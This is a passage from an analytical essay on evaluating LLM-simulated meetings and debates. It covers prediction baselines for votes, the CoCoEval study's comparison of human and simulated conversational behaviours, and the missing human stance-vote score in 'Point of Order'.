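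Thomas and colleagues report that using these links worked substantially better than classifying each speech alone. Human readers could also use a colleague's clearer speech, but the crowdworkers in *Point of Order* never saw one.

Recognising agreement was difficult, however. In the debates that Thomas and colleagues set aside for testing, 80.3% of references by name connected members who voted the same way, so a program that always guessed agreement would be right that often. The trained classifier was right only 81.1% of the time. A version trained on additional speeches about amendments did better on the debates used for tuning, where it scored 87.0% and always guessing agreement would have scored 81.5%. On the test debates it scored 80.1%, slightly worse than always guessing agreement.

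Party discipline creates a similar problem for predicting the votes themselves. Most votes in these debates were almost entirely along party lines. Thomas and colleagues kept party labels out of their program, but a member's speeches can still contain phrases typical of their party. If 95% of members vote with their party, a program that can identify each member's party can predict 95% of votes, even if it can't tell whether a speech supports the bill. A fair test would include members who broke with their party, or compare the program with one given only each member's party.

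Prediction looks even easier when votes are nearly unanimous. On the Federal Reserve's committee, always guessing yes would have been right 92.5% of the time. By the estimate above, a reader who identified every objection in the speeches and predicted that every objector would vote no would have been right at most 91% of the time. To do better than always guessing yes, the reader would also have needed to know when objectors dissent.

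Predicting a court's rulings from its judges' questions requires the same kind of baseline. If a court upheld 80% of convictions, a program could be right 80% of the time by always predicting that outcome, so a program that used the questions would have to do better to show that they helped. Judges' positions may also be harder to read. In an excerpt that Merrill and Srivastava publish from the simulated court, a judge asks the appellant whether he could have walked out of the police station at any time. A hostile judge might ask this, but so might one who favoured the appellant and wanted to give him a chance to answer the other side's best argument.

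Prediction accuracy is also limited as evidence of how closely people's votes follow their words. Thomas and colleagues label every speech with the speaker's final vote, which assumes that members spoke for the side they voted for. They acknowledge that a member's actual opinion may differ from the vote because of grandstanding, backroom deals or a change of mind. When their program predicts the wrong vote, it may have misclassified the speech, or the member may have argued for one side and voted for the other. To find out which, someone would have to label the speeches without knowing the votes.

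### Inconsistent behaviour in real and simulated conversations

In *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026) compared simulated conversations with human ones. Their framework, CoCoEval, counts ten kinds of behaviour that designers of dialogue systems usually treat as errors.

The researchers took 300 passages from real business, academic and government meetings and from debates. They gave a model information about the participants, a summary of the conversation so far and its last 30 turns, and had it write the next 30. They then compared these with the 30 turns people actually spoke, using o4-mini to judge both versions.

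The table shows the average number of turns with each behaviour per 30-turn passage. GPT-4.1 wrote the simulations one turn at a time, first with an ordinary prompt to sound human and then after fine-tuning on human conversations.

| Behaviour | What the speaker does | People | Ordinary prompt | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical contradiction | Contradicts an earlier statement or the speaker's own description | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
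| Factual inaccuracy | Says something false | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Misunderstanding | Misinterprets another participant | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Redundant information | Talks at length but adds little | 0.38 | 1.46 | 2.44 |
| Repetition | Needlessly repeats information | 0.71 | 1.07 | 3.76 |
| Persistent disagreement | Keeps rejecting a position despite consensus or evidence | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
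| Interruption | Cuts someone off | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Off topic | Strays from the subject | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Under-answering | Evades a question | 1.24 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Unclear intent | Leaves the meaning unclear | 1.35 | 0.00 | 0.52 |

With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4.1 showed seven of the ten behaviours less often than people do and the other three more often. One of those three was persistent disagreement, and the excess came entirely from one set of formal debates, where it appeared 1.40 times per passage, compared with 0.34 among people. When GPT-4.1 wrote all 30 turns at once, nearly all ten behaviours disappeared. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4 gave broadly similar results, though Claude showed less of these behaviours than the others even when it wrote one turn at a time. All three models are much less capable than those of late 2026.

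Kamoi and colleagues then gave the models the list of ten behaviours and told them to match how often each one occurred in the preceding conversation, but the models overdid the behaviours. On a ten-point scale of overall consistency, human conversations scored 5.2. GPT-4.1, writing one turn at a time, scored 8.2 with the ordinary prompt and 1.3 with the list.

After fine-tuning, it scored 5.3, almost the same as people, but the table shows that it repeated itself about five times as often. An overall score can therefore match the human one even when the behaviour differs, and the same could happen with stance-vote consistency.

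None of the ten behaviours concerns votes. The closest is logical contradiction, for which the automatic judge was unreliable. Its counts correlated at only 0.04 with those of five human annotators, who themselves agreed only weakly (0.21). The difference between 0.17 for people and 0.00 for simulated speakers is therefore weak evidence that people contradict themselves more often.

The results for evasion are more convincing. Counts of under-answering from o4-mini correlated at 0.66 with the annotators' counts. It flagged more than twice as many turns as they did, so the figure of 1.24 for people may be too high. Despite this tendency to overcount, it found no evasive turns by GPT-4.1 with the ordinary prompt. In one set of government committee meetings, it found 2.56 such turns per passage among people and none in the simulation.

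If real committee members often dodge questions and simulated ones always answer, the simulated members' positions may be easier to identify. A simulation could then get a higher stance-vote score even if real members vote in line with their true positions just as closely.

### Realism or traceable reasons

Kamoi and colleagues believe that simulated conversations should contain inconsistent and uncollaborative behaviour about as often as human ones do. Such behaviour leads to attempts to clear up a misunderstanding or persuade a holdout, so removing it changes how the conversation develops. Merrill and Srivastava want simulated agents to make coherent decisions and vote in line with their stated positions.

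Realism matters most for forecasting what a particular board will do, or for training a new chair, who would be badly prepared for members who evade questions after practising only with agents that answer every one. It also matters for testing a procedural rule meant to deal with misunderstandings or obstruction, because the rule can't help if the agents never cause either.

Traceable decisions matter more when researchers want to know which reasons support a choice. For example, a board might ask a panel of agents to debate a draft policy and use their objections to improve it. The agents don't need to be as evasive as real politicians for this purpose. If an agent objects to the cost and then votes yes, the board needs to know whether someone answered the objection.

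The two aims conflict most in "what-if" studies, such as an experiment on giving members more time to speak. Researchers need to trace votes to arguments, but also need the link to be as weak as it is on the real board. If the real chair usually gets her way whatever the others say, agents that always vote as they spoke would make longer debates look more influential than they are.

Adding random inconsistency would not solve this. In the known mismatches on the real committee, members objected and then voted yes. A simulation that reversed 15% of its votes at random could score 85%, in the middle of the Federal Reserve's estimated range, but most of the reversed votes would be supporters voting no, because supporters outnumber objectors.

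I think researchers should try to reproduce the reasons for human inconsistency, not just its frequency. The simulated rate-setting committee that Hadulla describes does some of this by including private views and a penalty for dissent. Researchers could vary the penalty to see its effect. This would meet much of what both sides want, though someone would have to estimate the right penalty from real meetings.

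### The missing human score in *Point of Order*

Merrill and Srivastava reported stance-vote scores only for simulations, not for their real meetings, and they treat a higher score as better. They also did not report how many of the real votes in their validation examples GPT-5 or the crowdworkers found consistent.

Without a score for the real bodies, we can't say which simulation is most faithful. LLaMA with action tags scored 0.925 before fine-tuning and 0.740 after it. Fine-tuning made these agents less realistic in this respect if the real bodies would score 0.95, but more realistic if they would score 0.75. It lowered the score in four of the six comparisons, and any of those declines could have brought the agents closer to the real bodies.

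The lack of a baseline from real meetings also makes it harder to allow for the judge's errors. If GPT-5 marks some consistent votes as inconsistent, it should do so for real meetings too. Scoring real and simulated meetings with the same judge would remove part of the error from the comparison, provided that GPT-5 is about equally accurate on both.

The responsiveness scores have the same problem. Merrill and Srivastava again treat higher scores as better, but CoCoEval suggests that real committee members often evade questions, so an agent that always answers may be a poor imitation of a councillor.

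Merrill and Srivastava could fill much of this gap, because they already have transcripts of 32 real school-board meetings and 80 council meetings. The court would be harder to study because its judges vote after the hearing, so researchers would need to match the judges' remarks with the published decisions. Even on the school board, members may vote by saying "aye" together, so researchers may have to find individual votes in the official minutes.

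Researchers should report two rates for both the real meetings and the simulations: how often members who objected voted no, and how often members who spoke in favour voted yes. If nearly everyone supports most motions, a single score would mostly reflect the second group. Estimating the first rate to within about ten percentage points would take around 100 objections. If members object before one in ten of their votes, that means about 1,000 individual votes, or some 140 motions on a seven-member board. Researchers would need more objections if a few members made most of them.
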